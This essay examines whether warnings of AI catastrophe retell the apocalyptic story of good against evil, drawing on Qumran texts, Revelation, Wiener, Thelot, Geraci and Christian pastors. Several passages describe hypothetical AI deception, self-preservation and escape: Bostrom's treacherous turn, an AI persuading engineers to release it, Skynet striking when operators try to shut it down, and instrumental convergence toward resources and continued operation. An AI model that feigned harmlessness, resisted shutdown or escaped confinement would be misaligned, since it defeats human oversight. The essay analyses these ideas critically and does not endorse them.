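# Good against evil in AI catastrophe stories: the adversary, indifference and engineering failure

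## What dualism and the adversary mean in apocalyptic tradition

AI catastrophe stories are arguments and fiction about how artificial intelligence could kill most people or take the future out of human hands. Some critics say these stories retell the much older apocalyptic story of good against evil, with the machine as Antichrist or Beast and its developers as agents of ruin. Many of the people who issue the warnings answer that they are describing an indifferent system or an engineering failure, neither of which involves hatred. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the older story, and the popular version of it is unreliable. For instance, the word "Antichrist" never appears in the Book of Revelation.

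A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program is not a superintelligence, because it outperforms people only at chess. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or humanity, want. A badly chosen training target can cause it as easily as anything resembling ill will. Norbert Wiener (1950) raised this worry before these terms were in use, warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to make the decisions people would have made, or decisions they could accept. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, also wrote about devils.

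### Cosmic and ethical dualism

Apocalyptic writing took shape among Jews in the last centuries before Christ, in a time of foreign domination and religious upheaval. The introduction to *Antichrist* (Widholm and McGinn, 2001), an interview with the historian of Christianity Bernard McGinn, describes one of the genre's main devices. Writers retold past and present oppression as prophecy and added an ending in which God defeats the oppressor and rewards the faithful.

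Scholars call much of this literature dualist, but they use the word in several senses. In a 1997 essay on the Dead Sea Scrolls, the Jewish manuscripts from the caves near Qumran, the New Testament scholar Jörg Frey distinguished ten types of dualism, which de Looijer (2013) reviews in *The Qumran Paradigm*. The most extreme is metaphysical dualism, in which two causal powers of equal rank oppose each other, as in Zoroastrianism, the ancient religion of Persia. Frey finds none of it in Judaism. Jewish texts instead have cosmic dualism, in which opposing forces of good and evil, light and darkness, divide the world and humanity between them, but are neither the ultimate causes of things nor co-eternal. Ethical dualism only divides people, sorting them into two mutually exclusive groups by their virtues and vices, and a writer can hold it without believing in any devil. In psychological dualism,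 good and evil impulses fight inside one person. Frey's other types concern pairs such as heaven and earth, body and soul, or believers and unbelievers.

Frey argues that a last judgement, a final war or the annihilation of evil does not make a text dualist. By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe story is not dualist just because everyone dies at the end.

The Treatise on the Two Spirits combines cosmic dualism, between two opposed princes, with ethical dualism, between the two groups of people they rule. It is part of the Community Rule, a scroll from the first Qumran cave that sets out a Jewish religious community's discipline and some of its doctrines. In the translation that the Biblical Archaeology Society prints, God creates human beings to govern the world and appoints two spirits for them, truth and falsehood, until the time of his "visitation". The Prince of Light rules the children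 of righteousness, and the Angel of Darkness rules the children of falsehood. *Psychological Essentialism in Serek ha-Yaḥad and the Two Spirits Treatise* draws on experimental psychology to argue that the Community Rule, Serek ha-Yaḥad in Hebrew, reflects a belief that outsiders are inherently different beings.

Neither prince is God's rival, though, because God made both. COJS, the Center for Online Judaic Studies, explains the arrangement as an answer to the problem of evil. The community accepted from Isaiah that God created both light and darkness, but could not accept that evil came directly from him, so it placed two spirits in between as his agents. *The Exegetical Character of 1QS 3:13-4:26* (the numbers are the scholarly reference for the Treatise) goes further and finds in the text a claim that the opposition of good and evil is part of God's perfect creation. John J. Collins writes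 in *The Two Spirits and the Origin of Evil* that the imagery of light and darkness clearly draws on Zoroastrianism. If he is right, the Jewish writers adopted the Persian contrast but not the equality of the two powers.

They also treated the outcome as certain. The War Scroll, another Qumran text, describes the last battle between the two sides. One line, which Open Bible Data quotes, announces the day that God has already appointed for the overthrow of the prince of wickedness.

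Scholars disagree about which form of dualism came first at Qumran. Peter von der Osten-Sacken argued in 1969 that it began with ideas about the final war and only later became an ethic for daily conduct. Jean Duhaime argued in 1987 that the contrast between righteous and wicked people came first, from the wisdom literature, and that editors later added the two supernatural opponents. Frey thinks both were wrong to look for a single line of development. All three scholars treat the two camps of people and the two cosmic powers as separable, so a story about AI could have either without the other.

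De Looijer argues that once scholars had decided the Qumran community was a sect, the label led them to read ordinary difference and opposition as dualism. A critic who begins by calling AI warnings apocalyptic risks reading dualism into them in the same way.

### The adversaries, text by text

The New Testament has several enemies of the last days, and later tradition ran them together. Taken separately they are quite unlike one another.

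The dragon of Revelation 12 comes closest to a cosmic enemy. In the text that the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) publishes, it stands before a woman in labour, waiting to devour her child. The child escapes to God's throne, war breaks out in heaven, and the archangel Michael and his angels defeat the dragon, which falls to earth with its followers. Revelation identifies it as the Devil and Satan, the deceiver of the whole world. The dragon has both will and hatred, and it has already lost the decisive battle. In the Vatican's *New American Bible*, it comes down "in great fury" because it knows that it has little time, and it immediately pursues the woman.

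In Revelation 13, the dragon acts on earth through two beasts. The first rises out of the sea with seven heads and ten horns, and the dragon gives it his throne. One of its heads has a mortal wound that has healed, and the whole world worships the beast. The notes in USCCB's *Revelation* identify this beast as the Roman Empire and its heads as the emperors. They link the wound to a popular legend that Nero would come back from the dead, and give Nero's name, in Hebrew letters, as the most likely solution to the number 666.

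The second beast comes up out of the earth, has two horns like a lamb's and speaks like a dragon. It brings down fire from heaven and tells people to make an image of the first beast. Then it breathes life into the image, so that the image can speak and have anyone who refuses to worship it put to death. Nobody may buy or sell without the beast's mark. Some Christian readers now connect the speaking image with AI.

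The beasts in Revelation act only with permission, which commentators usually understand to come from God. The first beast is given authority for forty-two months, and the second can perform only the signs it is allowed. So even Revelation, the most warlike book in the New Testament, does not express metaphysical dualism in Frey's sense.

The name "antichrist" comes from the letters of John. *The Accursed One*, a First Things review of McGinn's book on the subject, quotes 1 John 2:18, where the writer tells his readers that many antichrists have already come. These antichrists are people who emerge from the community of believers without truly belonging to it, rather than monsters or tyrants, and they can be recognized by their denial that Jesus Christ came in the flesh.

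The lawless one of 2 Thessalonians 2 is again a single figure. In the Vatican's *New American Bible*, he exalts himself above every object of worship, sits in the temple of God and claims to be a god. He performs false signs and wonders through Satan's power. For now something holds him back, described as "what is restraining" in one verse and "the one who restrains" in the next. The letter's author, traditionally identified as Paul, assumes that his readers know what he means, but nobody since has been sure. Theologians call this restrainer by the Greek word, *katechon*. Once it has gone, the lawless one appears and Jesus kills him with the breath of his mouth. The restrainer's role is awkward because delaying the lawless one also delays the return of Christ. The deceiver also carries out God's sentence on the people who refused the truth, since in the verses that follow, as Perseids' *Second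 Letter to the Thessalonians* translates them, God himself sends them a "working of error" so that they believe the lie.

In Revelation 11:18, in a hymn after the seventh trumpet, the elders around God's throne announce that the time has come to destroy "those who destroy the earth". The same Greek verb, which can also mean "corrupt", describes both the crime and the punishment. There is no monster in this verse either, and the destroyers have no name or stated motive. They are the closest parallel in these texts to a reckless AI developer, whom a critic would condemn for the ruin he causes, whatever he intended.

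### Counterfeit goodness and the long list of candidates

All of these figures deceive, except the destroyers of the earth. The second beast has horns like a lamb, which is Revelation's emblem of Christ. The first beast's healed wound looks like a resurrection. The lawless one sits where God should sit, and John's antichrists pass for Christians. McGinn describes a tradition that alternates between two pictures of final evil, the savage persecutor and the master of religious fraud, with both always present to some degree. A machine that people welcomed because they thought it would end disease and poverty would therefore fit the role of the adversary better than a robot that opened fire on them.

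This makes the identification very hard to refute, because both cruelty and kindness count as evidence for it. *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, describes asking ChatGPT whether it was the antichrist and jokes that its answer, no, is what the real antichrist would say.

Because so little rules anybody out, the list of candidates has grown long. Word on Fire's list runs from Nero through Muhammad, Martin Luther, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Hitler to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and internet theorists have since added Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Arc Magazine adds the emperor Frederick II, Pope John XXII and Mussolini. It includes Luther as an accuser, because he called the papacy as an institution the Antichrist. By the seventeenth century, McGinn says, so many Christian groups were calling each other Antichrist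 that many people despaired of the language and gave it up. Christians also applied the name to Jews, Muslims and heretics, and McGinn holds the practice responsible for much conflict and persecution. He thinks taking the Antichrist literally, and therefore politically, is a dangerous error.

Every literal identification of the adversary has failed so far, at least in that the end of the world did not follow. That is a good reason to distrust the method, but a weaker reason to dismiss the fear behind a particular identification. People who called Hitler the Antichrist were right to fear him, even though they were wrong about the end of the world.

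McGinn draws attention to two features of the older teaching that are easy to miss in the list of suspects. First, early preachers such as Origen and Augustine warned their congregations against being Antichrists themselves, though they did not deny that a final Antichrist would come. Second, the mainstream tradition held that the Antichrist was fully human, a man whom Satan inhabits in a unique way, and rejected the idea that he was Satan made flesh. Keeping the Antichrist human kept Satan's power well below God's. Taken strictly, this teaching also means that a machine could not be the Antichrist and could only play a supporting part, such as the image that speaks.

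### Evil as a power and evil as a lack

A dispute about what evil is underlies these figures. The Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, taught that evil is an independent power, as old as good and at war with it. Augustine was a Manichaean as a young man, before he became a Christian and a bishop in North Africa, but later rejected the idea. He argued that evil is the lack of a good that should be present, as blindness is the lack of sight, and not a thing in itself. McGinn warns against taking this for a mild view. A lack can deeply affect a person's life, and Augustine had a strong sense of evil's power and of how little the human will can do against it without grace.

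Wiener applied this theology to tactics. He wrote that a scientist plays a game against disorganisation and needs to know which kind of devil the opponent is. The Manichaean devil is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes the policy as soon as we show signs of discovering it. The Augustinian devil is "not a power in itself, but the measure of our own weakness". Finding it out may take everything we have, but once we have done so, it will not change its ways merely to confuse us again. Wiener calls it stupid compared with the Manichaean devil. He placed nature on the Augustinian side, and quoted Einstein's remark that God may be subtle but is not plain mean.

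Mistakes matter more against a Manichaean opponent than against an Augustinian one. Nature, which is Augustinian, does not study a physicist's methods and prepare a defence, so the physicist can take his time and be as good as his best moments. An alert chess opponent is Manichaean and punishes a single slip, which makes a player only as good as his worst moments. A safety engineer would want to know which kind of danger he faces, because a repaired fault stays repaired if the danger is Augustinian, while a Manichaean opponent may have watched the repair and adapted to it.

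Wiener noticed one case that doesn't fit the pair well. A germ that medicine seems to have conquered can mutate and show traits that look like a deliberate countermove, though it intends nothing. He mentions this only as a limit on his claim about nature, but it matters a good deal for AI because it separates two traits that his Manichaean devil combines. The germ adapts to the other side's defences without malice, the wish to do harm for its own sake. Those who say that a misaligned AI would be both dangerous and indifferent are making a similar claim, except that their machine might conceal itself on purpose. So when someone calls a machine an adversary, it is fair to ask whether they mean that it hates us, has a will of some other kind, or merely has goals that conflict with ours.

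Wiener also thought the Augustinian position hard to maintain, because at the slightest disturbance it breaks down into "a covert Manichaeanism". In his example, *Paradise Lost*, if God is omnipotent and Satan only his creature, the war in heaven is about as interesting as a professional wrestling match, so Milton has to let Satan believe, against his better knowledge, that he has some chance. Anyone who explains an AI disaster by telling a story about it has the same problem, since an opponent with a plan makes a better plot than a flaw in a training process. Wiener saw political movements slide the same way. He judged that Marx himself held the Augustinian view of evil as a lack of perfection, while the communists of Wiener's day were fighting a devil called capitalism. People can behave towards evil in ways that don't match what they profess about it, so evidence about one does not settle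 the other.

### A four-part test

To compare AI stories with this tradition, this reference uses a test of its own making. It is not a standard instrument in the study of religion. A story counts as cosmic dualism in the full sense when it has all four of these features:

1. Two opposed powers, one good and one evil. They need not be equals. This follows Frey's line between cosmic and metaphysical dualism, as de Looijer reports it.
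2. An adversary that wills evil. The dragon of Revelation 12 is the model, and Wiener's two devils supply the contrast. Concealment is not enough to meet this condition, and neither is a conflict of goals.
3. Humanity split into two camps. The source is Frey's ethical dualism, with the children of righteousness and the children of falsehood in the Treatise as the example.
4. Assured victory of the good. The War Scroll, Revelation 12 and 2 Thessalonians 2 all have it. So does a definition by the historian of religion Ugo Bianchi, which de Looijer sets against Frey's: for Bianchi, eschatological dualism (dualism about the end of things) requires that one principle finally overcomes the other.

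Revelation meets all four conditions. John's many antichrists, taken on their own, divide people into two camps but fight no war in heaven, and nature as Wiener describes it does not meet the second condition at all. This test is stricter than Frey's definition of cosmic dualism, which requires only opposed forces and a humanity divided between them, roughly the first and third conditions. A reader who prefers Frey's definition will therefore find more dualism in stories about AI.

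## The claim that AI catastrophe stories stage a fight between good and evil

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) argues that people who predict an AI catastrophe are retelling the traditional Jewish and Christian story of the end of the world. He thinks their warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. That conclusion requires a real resemblance between the two stories. Much of the resemblance is real, but the part about good and evil is less certain.

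### Thelot's six stages

Thelot starts from millenarianism, the belief that a cataclysm will transform society completely. He argues that most millenarian stories share the same six stages, and he finds a counterpart for each in talk about AI.

| Stage | In millenarian stories | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are unhappy with a bad and imperfect world | Human bodies are imperfect, and human intelligence is supposedly in genetic decline |
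| Prophecy | A warning of cataclysm calls on people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or social collapse, which usually only the worthy survive | People lose their jobs and AI agents upend society |
| Existential risk | Humanity may not survive | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A god steps in, or scientists make a breakthrough | A researcher solves the alignment problem, that of making AI share human values |
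| Utopia | A new age of peace and justice | Abundance, life on other planets, and a digital existence outside the body |

He then turns to Christianity and summarizes Revelation as a final confrontation between divine and demonic forces. In his summary, the Antichrist misleads humanity and gathers power until the returning Christ defeats him, though Revelation never uses the name "Antichrist". He writes that in AI stories "the Antichrist figure is often the superintelligence itself", because it deceives and persuades people and can imitate goodness while its own goals conflict with human values.

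The comparison is good as a description of conduct, because the superintelligence in these stories is a fraud of the kind that Bernard McGinn describes in his history of the Antichrist. Thelot takes his example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set out many of the standard scenarios. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system pretends to be harmless until it has enough power and resources to act openly. It might also manipulate people, or convince engineers to let it out of confinement. This deception distinguishes it from a natural hazard such as an asteroid, which could also kill everyone. The people who warn about AI put the deceiver in their own scenarios, so critics did not have to invent it.

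The mapping as a whole is weaker, because it combines the beliefs of two groups. Optimists believe in escape from the body and a digital paradise, while pessimists, whom Thelot calls "doomers", believe in a superintelligence that kills everyone. Neither group's story has both a paradise and something like an Antichrist. Combining them creates an inconsistency at the second stage, where the prophecy is a warning of disaster in Thelot's general scheme but a promise of freedom from death in the AI version. His separate summary of the pessimists' scenario also stops well short of the sixth stage: people build a superintelligence, and it outsmarts them, gains enormous power and destroys them all.

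Thelot could rightly answer that some people do believe both halves of the composite story. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) quotes Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, on technologists who expect artificial general intelligence, a system that matches human problem-solving in many fields, to guarantee salvation if it goes well and bring doom if it goes badly. These technologists are a particular group, though, and it would be a mistake to attribute their hopes to everyone who fears AI.

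The scheme itself also has a difficulty, because a story can evidently go through all six stages without anyone in it being evil. Thelot illustrates the fourth stage with forces of good and evil coming to a head and, in the same sentence, an approaching asteroid. His secular example of the fifth stage is scientists working out at the last second how to divert the asteroid. Matching AI to the stages shows that AI stories have a crisis and a hoped-for rescue, as a great many stories do, but it doesn't show whether they have a villain.

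### Demons, shoggoths and film machines

Critics can find stronger evidence of a villain in the images around AI. These images have several sources, and it matters whether one comes from someone warning about AI or from a screenwriter.

One of the best-known examples is Elon Musk's remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Musk warns of AI risk, although he has also built AI, first as a co-founder of OpenAI and later with his own company, xAI. Demons in Christian teaching hate human beings, so the word implies malice, but the target of Musk's comparison was the man, whose plan fails. Summoning stories also differ from Revelation in that the demon comes because somebody foolish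 called it, and usually no army of heaven is waiting to fight it.

The "shoggoth" also came from people close to the field. In December 2022 the Twitter user TetraspaceWest drew a language model as a shoggoth, next to a second shoggoth wearing a small smiley-face mask. Shoggoths are shapeless creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, made as slaves by an ancient race against which they rebelled. The mask stood for the further training, based on people's ratings of answers, that turns a raw predictor of text into a polite assistant. AI researchers shared the picture as a joke, and in 2023 *The New York Times* explained it to a general audience.

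TetraspaceWest told the newspaper that the shoggoth drawing did not necessarily imply that the model was evil, only that its true nature might be unknowable. This fits Lovecraft's fiction, where the most powerful beings are dangerous because human life means nothing to them, and where no good power exists to oppose them. The drawing is frightening, and a monster behind a friendly face is very close to the traditional picture of the Antichrist, which gives a critic some support. But it shows very little about what the hidden character wants.

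Entertainment has plainer villains, such as the Entity, an AI in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films that escapes its constraints, spreads through the world's computer networks and takes over nearly all the nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakis' *Who's Afraid of the Anti-God?* (2025), an essay first published in the Christian magazine *Providence*, lists the films' religious symbolism. Characters call the Entity an "Anti-God" and Gabriel, its human agent, a "dark messiah". Fanatics worship the Entity, and like Satan it fights by attacking truth. The essay considers the hero, Ethan Hunt, an obvious Christ figure because he resists the temptation of ultimate power, goes down into the depths and is ready to die for his friends. Hunt finally kills Gabriel and shuts the Entity in what the essay describes as a digital bottomless pit, an allusion to the fate of the dragon in Revelation.

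Nothing in the warnings about AI comes this close to a war between good and evil. Yet the film-makers cast the Entity in Satan's role without giving it a grievance like his. The essayist can find no reason why it wants to destroy humanity, and quotes a description of it as an "amoral" enemy.

The story of Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, resembles Revelation 12 quite closely, whether or not anyone planned it. In the first film (1984), Skynet has already lost its war against the human survivors, so it sends a killer back in time to murder their leader's mother before he is born. The dragon also turns on a mother after losing the decisive battle. Skynet's motive again differs from the dragon's. It decides that all people are a threat, and in the 1991 sequel it attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Fear for its own survival would explain the first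 strike without any hatred. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) depicts a machine that clearly does hate, a war computer that wipes out the rest of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them.

The press uses such images from fiction to discuss real systems. *The Gods of Logic* (Harper's, 2024), an essay about artificial intelligence, opens with the Butlerian Jihad, the holy war against thinking machines in the background of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and presents it as a crusade to overthrow "the god of machine-logic". By September 2025 the religious tone was itself news, and *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), a report for the Associated Press, discussed why language about technology was sounding increasingly religious.

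The evil machines in this collection therefore come mainly from novelists and film-makers. Musk's demon is an image of overconfidence, and TetraspaceWest's monster is an image of not knowing what a system is really like. Audiences can predictably hear malice in these images, but neither is good evidence that people who fear AI believe in an evil power.

### The dualism that Geraci found

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, is an obvious authority for the view that belief about AI is apocalyptic. He named the movement he studied "Apocalyptic AI", and Thelot cites him in the essay's first paragraph. Readers who know his work only second-hand could easily take it as support for the idea that the machine is evil. For example, the description of his 2010 book from Oxford University Press refers to a believer "trapped in a dualistic universe", and these readers could naturally suppose that the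 two sides of that universe are good and evil, with the machine on the evil side.

The opposing sides are mostly mind and body. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the article that set out the idea, Geraci (2008) names three major elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The list does not include an adversary. Geraci finds these elements in AI enthusiasts, above all Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

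*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the reasoning of both men, who regard the future they describe as inevitable. They think the mind is valuable but the body limits it, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Because computing power grows exponentially, they argue, machine intelligence will soon overtake human intelligence. At about the same time, people will understand the brain well enough to copy a mind into a robot. The copied minds will later give up even robot bodies and live in virtual worlds, where they will simulate the dead so exactly that the simulations count as the original people. Eventually the copied minds will spread through the cosmos and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.

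In the same article, Geraci writes that God defeats the "forces of evil" in the ancient apocalypses. In his account of Moravec and Kurzweil, evolution takes God's place and defeats "the bodily limitations that currently alienate human beings". In Norbert Wiener's terms, these limitations are an Augustinian devil, an opponent with no plans of its own.

The machine is on the good side of the division. *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, 2019) lists the pairs that Geraci attributes to the movement: knowledge, machine, mind and the virtual are good, while ignorance, biology, body and the physical are bad. It also quotes Geraci's 2010 book, where Apocalyptic AI "resolves a dualistic conflict between the mundane physical and the transcendental virtual". It is therefore a mistake to cite this dualism as evidence that people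 see AI as the Beast. Moravec did consider the possibility of bad machines, but he expected antisocial software to sell poorly and manufacturers to stop making it.

Geraci does sometimes connect AI with the struggle against evil. The passage that best supports the critics comes from a later book, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci writes that ancient apocalyptic traditions supply the structures that guide present-day perspectives on AI. He describes those structures as a dualistic worldview in which evil appears to be winning until a future redemption abolishes it. This passage directly links AI to the dualism of good and evil, and it deserves some weight.

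Geraci narrows the claim in the pages that follow. He is describing Jews and Christians under Greek and Roman rule, and the evils he mentions are the foreign domination, oppression by sinners and religious corruption they faced. He calls death the most visible sign of evil's reign. If death is the evil, a technology that promises immortality is on the redeemer's side, so even this passage does not put an evil machine at the centre of the story.

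Not all of Geraci's authors promise paradise. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick gave his book *March of the Machines* the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. Geraci also notes that novelists who take up these ideas look for what could go wrong, which he explains by the need for ideas in fiction to drive a plot. Charles Stross, for instance, writes about selfish and domineering machines. Wiener had noticed the same need in Milton.

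Ali finds it puzzling that the Antichrist "remains unidentified in Geraci's oeuvre", since one of Geraci's sources discusses the figure. He thinks the gap has political meaning. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist, and Ali argues that Christian Europe formed its identity against such an enemy. He suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may continue this history, as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance when other people challenge it. If he is right, the machine in AI stories stands for a human adversary. His evidence concerns the history of apocalyptic belief and the membership of the AI movement, which he describes as predominantly white, male and Western. This evidence may help explain whose fears get attention, but it does not establish that anyone who fears a superintelligence thinks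 of it as evil. His remark about the missing Antichrist is another reason not to cite Geraci for an Antichrist in AI stories.

### Are there two opposed powers?

The first part of the four-part test requires two opposed powers, one good and one evil. *Mission: Impossible* passes if Hunt counts as a power, and the essay in Kritik Bakis gives good reasons to count him as one. Moravec's and Kurzweil's stories fail because a body that wears out is not a power. Warnings about misaligned superintelligence are harder to judge, starting with whether they include a good power.

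No god intervenes in AI catastrophe stories. In Thelot's mapping, the saviour is the researcher who solves the alignment problem, but researchers are also building the thing that humanity needs saving from. The aligned and misaligned superintelligences are usually two possible outcomes of the same project, so they never fight each other. In the version Samuel describes, a single technology brings either salvation or doom. A story in which a friendly superintelligence defended people against a hostile one would be much closer to the old pattern of good fighting evil.

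Geraci's work on science fiction also points towards a single power that both threatens and saves. *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* compares people's response to intelligent machines with the experience of the holy as the theologian Rudolf Otto described it in 1917, a mixture of fear at God's otherness and attraction to his saving grace. Bishop (2021), in *Rudolf Otto's 'Holy'*, quotes Geraci's summary: "Technology promises salvation with one hand while threatening damnation with the other." In an interview, TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, Geraci gives an example from the second *Terminator* film, in which Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot frightens the young John Connor in a shopping mall and then saves him from a newer model. On this account, the intelligent machine of fiction resembles Otto's God more than the devil.

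Thelot's own explanation of misalignment weakens the case for calling the AI evil, because it doesn't require a hostile motive. He writes that a system is misaligned if it does not share human values or if its goal "is followed blindly". His example is Bostrom's paperclip-making machine, which might use up all the Earth's resources, including people, because nobody gave it explicit safeguards. Unlike the lawless one of 2 Thessalonians, who claims to be a god and knows what he is opposing, the machine isn't opposed to God or goodness. This is roughly what people mean when they call a misaligned AI indifferent.

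Thelot could reply that he was describing a role, which the machine plays whatever its reasons. This reply has some merit. A machine can pursue a goal without evaluating whether it is worth having, and still predict that people might switch it off. It would then have a reason to deceive them, seem kind and gather power, as the Antichrist does. Thelot calls all these tactics "instrumental convergence", but the term refers to a narrower thesis, that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. That thesis explains how the Antichrist's behaviour could come from a goal as trivial as making paperclips.

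Thelot's comparison therefore still describes what the machine does, but it no longer supports the idea of a fight between good and evil, because the machine opposes people over conflicting goals and need not hate them. Thelot largely concedes this when he names the Antichrist, since he attributes the false kindness to misaligned goals and doesn't mention malice. The warnings fail the first part of the test, which requires a good power and an evil one, because they contain only one dangerous power that opposes humanity.

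### Is the good sure to win?

An essay in Kritik Bakis argues that Christians should be the last people to panic about AI, because they already believe in a malevolent, invisible superintelligence that seeks to destroy them, and believe that they will win. The essay treats the ending as certain, as ancient apocalyptic writers did.

Geraci's optimists are nearly as confident. They think the transition to a machine future is inevitable and morally good. In an interview with AI and Faith, he said that ancient and technological believers both trust in an imminent passage to "a glorious and perfect new world". In the Hunger for Wholeness podcast episode *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he called the apocalyptic story about technology "deeply, profoundly hopeful". Moravec and Kurzweil therefore fit the fourth part of the test, assured victory of the good, very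 well. But their story has no evil power for the good to defeat, so they are not cosmic dualists in the full sense.

The people who warn of catastrophe are in a different position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Thelot treats as seminal for the pessimists, and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People might still avoid the condition in the title, but if it is met, defeat is total and no redeemer follows.

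Thelot describes the ending in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He writes that salvation or damnation depends on whether a few technologists can align the machine, which makes the outcome uncertain. In the next sentence he writes that in both the Christian and the AI narrative the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". The warnings fit the first description, while Revelation and perhaps some of the optimists fit the second. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone do not see the killing as a necessary step towards anything.

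Films differ on this point. Hunt defeats the Entity, although the *Providence* essayist thinks the survivors' weary smiles suggest that they lost too much in winning. Geraci argues that most Hollywood films labelled "apocalyptic" are better described as eschatological, since they show the end of the old world without the new and perfect one that apocalyptic believers expect, even if the hero saves what was already there.

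A defender of the good-against-evil reading might correctly object that religious preachers also issue urgent warnings, so urgency cannot show that the ending is open. A preacher who is certain that God will win can still fear that his listeners will end up on the losing side. In the AI warnings, however, the fate of humanity as a whole is uncertain, so they fail the last part of the test as well as the first.

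AI catastrophe stories are closer to the Book of Jonah than to Revelation. Geraci distinguishes apocalypses proper from older prophetic oracles such as Isaiah's, and some biblical prophecy is conditional. Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people repent and God spares them. Someone who warns about AI in the hope that developers will stop is making the same kind of prediction, and has no reason to make it unless the outcome can still change.

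## Christian readings: AI as a tool of the Antichrist, and Peter Thiel's reverse casting

Most people who warn about superintelligence don't mention a devil. Many Christians believe in one, and some expect the events of Revelation 13 to happen literally, perhaps soon and with the help of computers. The best-known of these believers don't think the machine itself is God's enemy, though one would expect that view from them more than from anyone else. The investor Peter Thiel, who takes the Antichrist as seriously as they do, even counts people who warn about AI among the Antichrist's helpers.

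### The person behind the machine

In *Is AI the Antichrist?*, the American megachurch pastor Greg Laurie (2026) answers no, because he thinks the Bible predicts a literal person. He expects a world leader whose rise will begin the great tribulation, a period of suffering that ends when Christ returns. He finds it "very possible" that AI will have a part in these events, and gives the speaking image of Revelation 13 as an example. He writes that such an image was hard to picture until recently, but that advances in robots and AI make it look less far-fetched. On this reading, AI would be a tool of the Antichrist, who sets up the image and demands worship.

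Laurie also has a worry that doesn't depend on any prediction. "Antichrist" can mean "instead of Christ" as well as "against Christ", and he uses "antichrist behavior" to describe looking to a machine instead of God for wisdom, guidance or companionship. In this case the user is at fault. Laurie uses AI himself and thinks it can be a great tool.

In September 2026 the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported the views of several other pastors. Philip Anthony Mitchell of Atlanta expects AI to play a large role in the end times, and Mike Signorelli told podcast listeners that it is integral to getting the Antichrist. Both men, like Laurie, accept that people can also use AI for good, but they fear that the Antichrist, as Satan's agent, could use it to trick people into worshipping him.

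Some believers give the machine a larger role and identify it with the second beast. This reading comes closer to saying that the machine wills evil, because the second beast is itself a deceiver, while an image speaks only because somebody made it speak. But the second beast still works for another power. Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who wrote a book on AI, goes furthest of the people Cumhuriyet names, calling AI a possible candidate for the Antichrist. He adds that he doesn't know who or what the Antichrist is, and he sees little use in reading the Bible for forecasts.

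Joseph Hutchinson, who preaches to a Baptist congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina, warned in a sermon that "AI wants to be God," according to a Wall Street Journal column that Mint carried. Taken literally, this gives a machine the ambition of the lawless one in 2 Thessalonians. But Hutchinson probably doesn't mean it literally, since he agrees with President Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He also hopes that AI will find cures for illnesses, and his stated worry is that somebody could misuse the power.

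John Lennox argues that AI itself can't be blamed for the evil people do with it. He is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and a Christian apologist, and his recent book *God, AI and the End of History* is a commentary on Revelation. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he compares AI to a sharp knife, which people can use for surgery or murder. "You can only blame a moral being," he says, and he doesn't consider a machine one because it isn't conscious and knows nothing about right and wrong.

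Lennox then qualifies the comparison. He thinks operators and their systems are now so closely linked that it would be wrong to separate them too sharply, and that recent AI shows a restricted but real kind of agency. He imagines a system whose overall goal is to make money from young people's phones, and which might keep them scrolling by methods its designers never thought of. He also retells the paperclip story, in which humanity is irrelevant to the AI. Lennox believes in Satan, but he can explain the danger of AI without attributing hatred to it.

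Lennox thinks that the lawless one of 2 Thessalonians matches the world ruler of Revelation 13, and that he will be a human being who is empowered by Satan and declares himself God. Lennox sees a modern parallel in *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark. As Lennox retells one of its scenarios, an AI ends up controlling the world's economy, and everyone has to wear a bracelet that records what they say and where they go. If someone breaks the rules, the central government can make the bracelet inject a lethal poison. Lennox finds this uncannily like the mark of the beast, and argues that people who take Tegmark seriously should look at the Bible again. But two authors could produce this likeness without either having foreseen anything. A ruler who controls trade and kills the disobedient is easy to imagine, and Lennox himself says that Christians under the Caesars already faced the beast.

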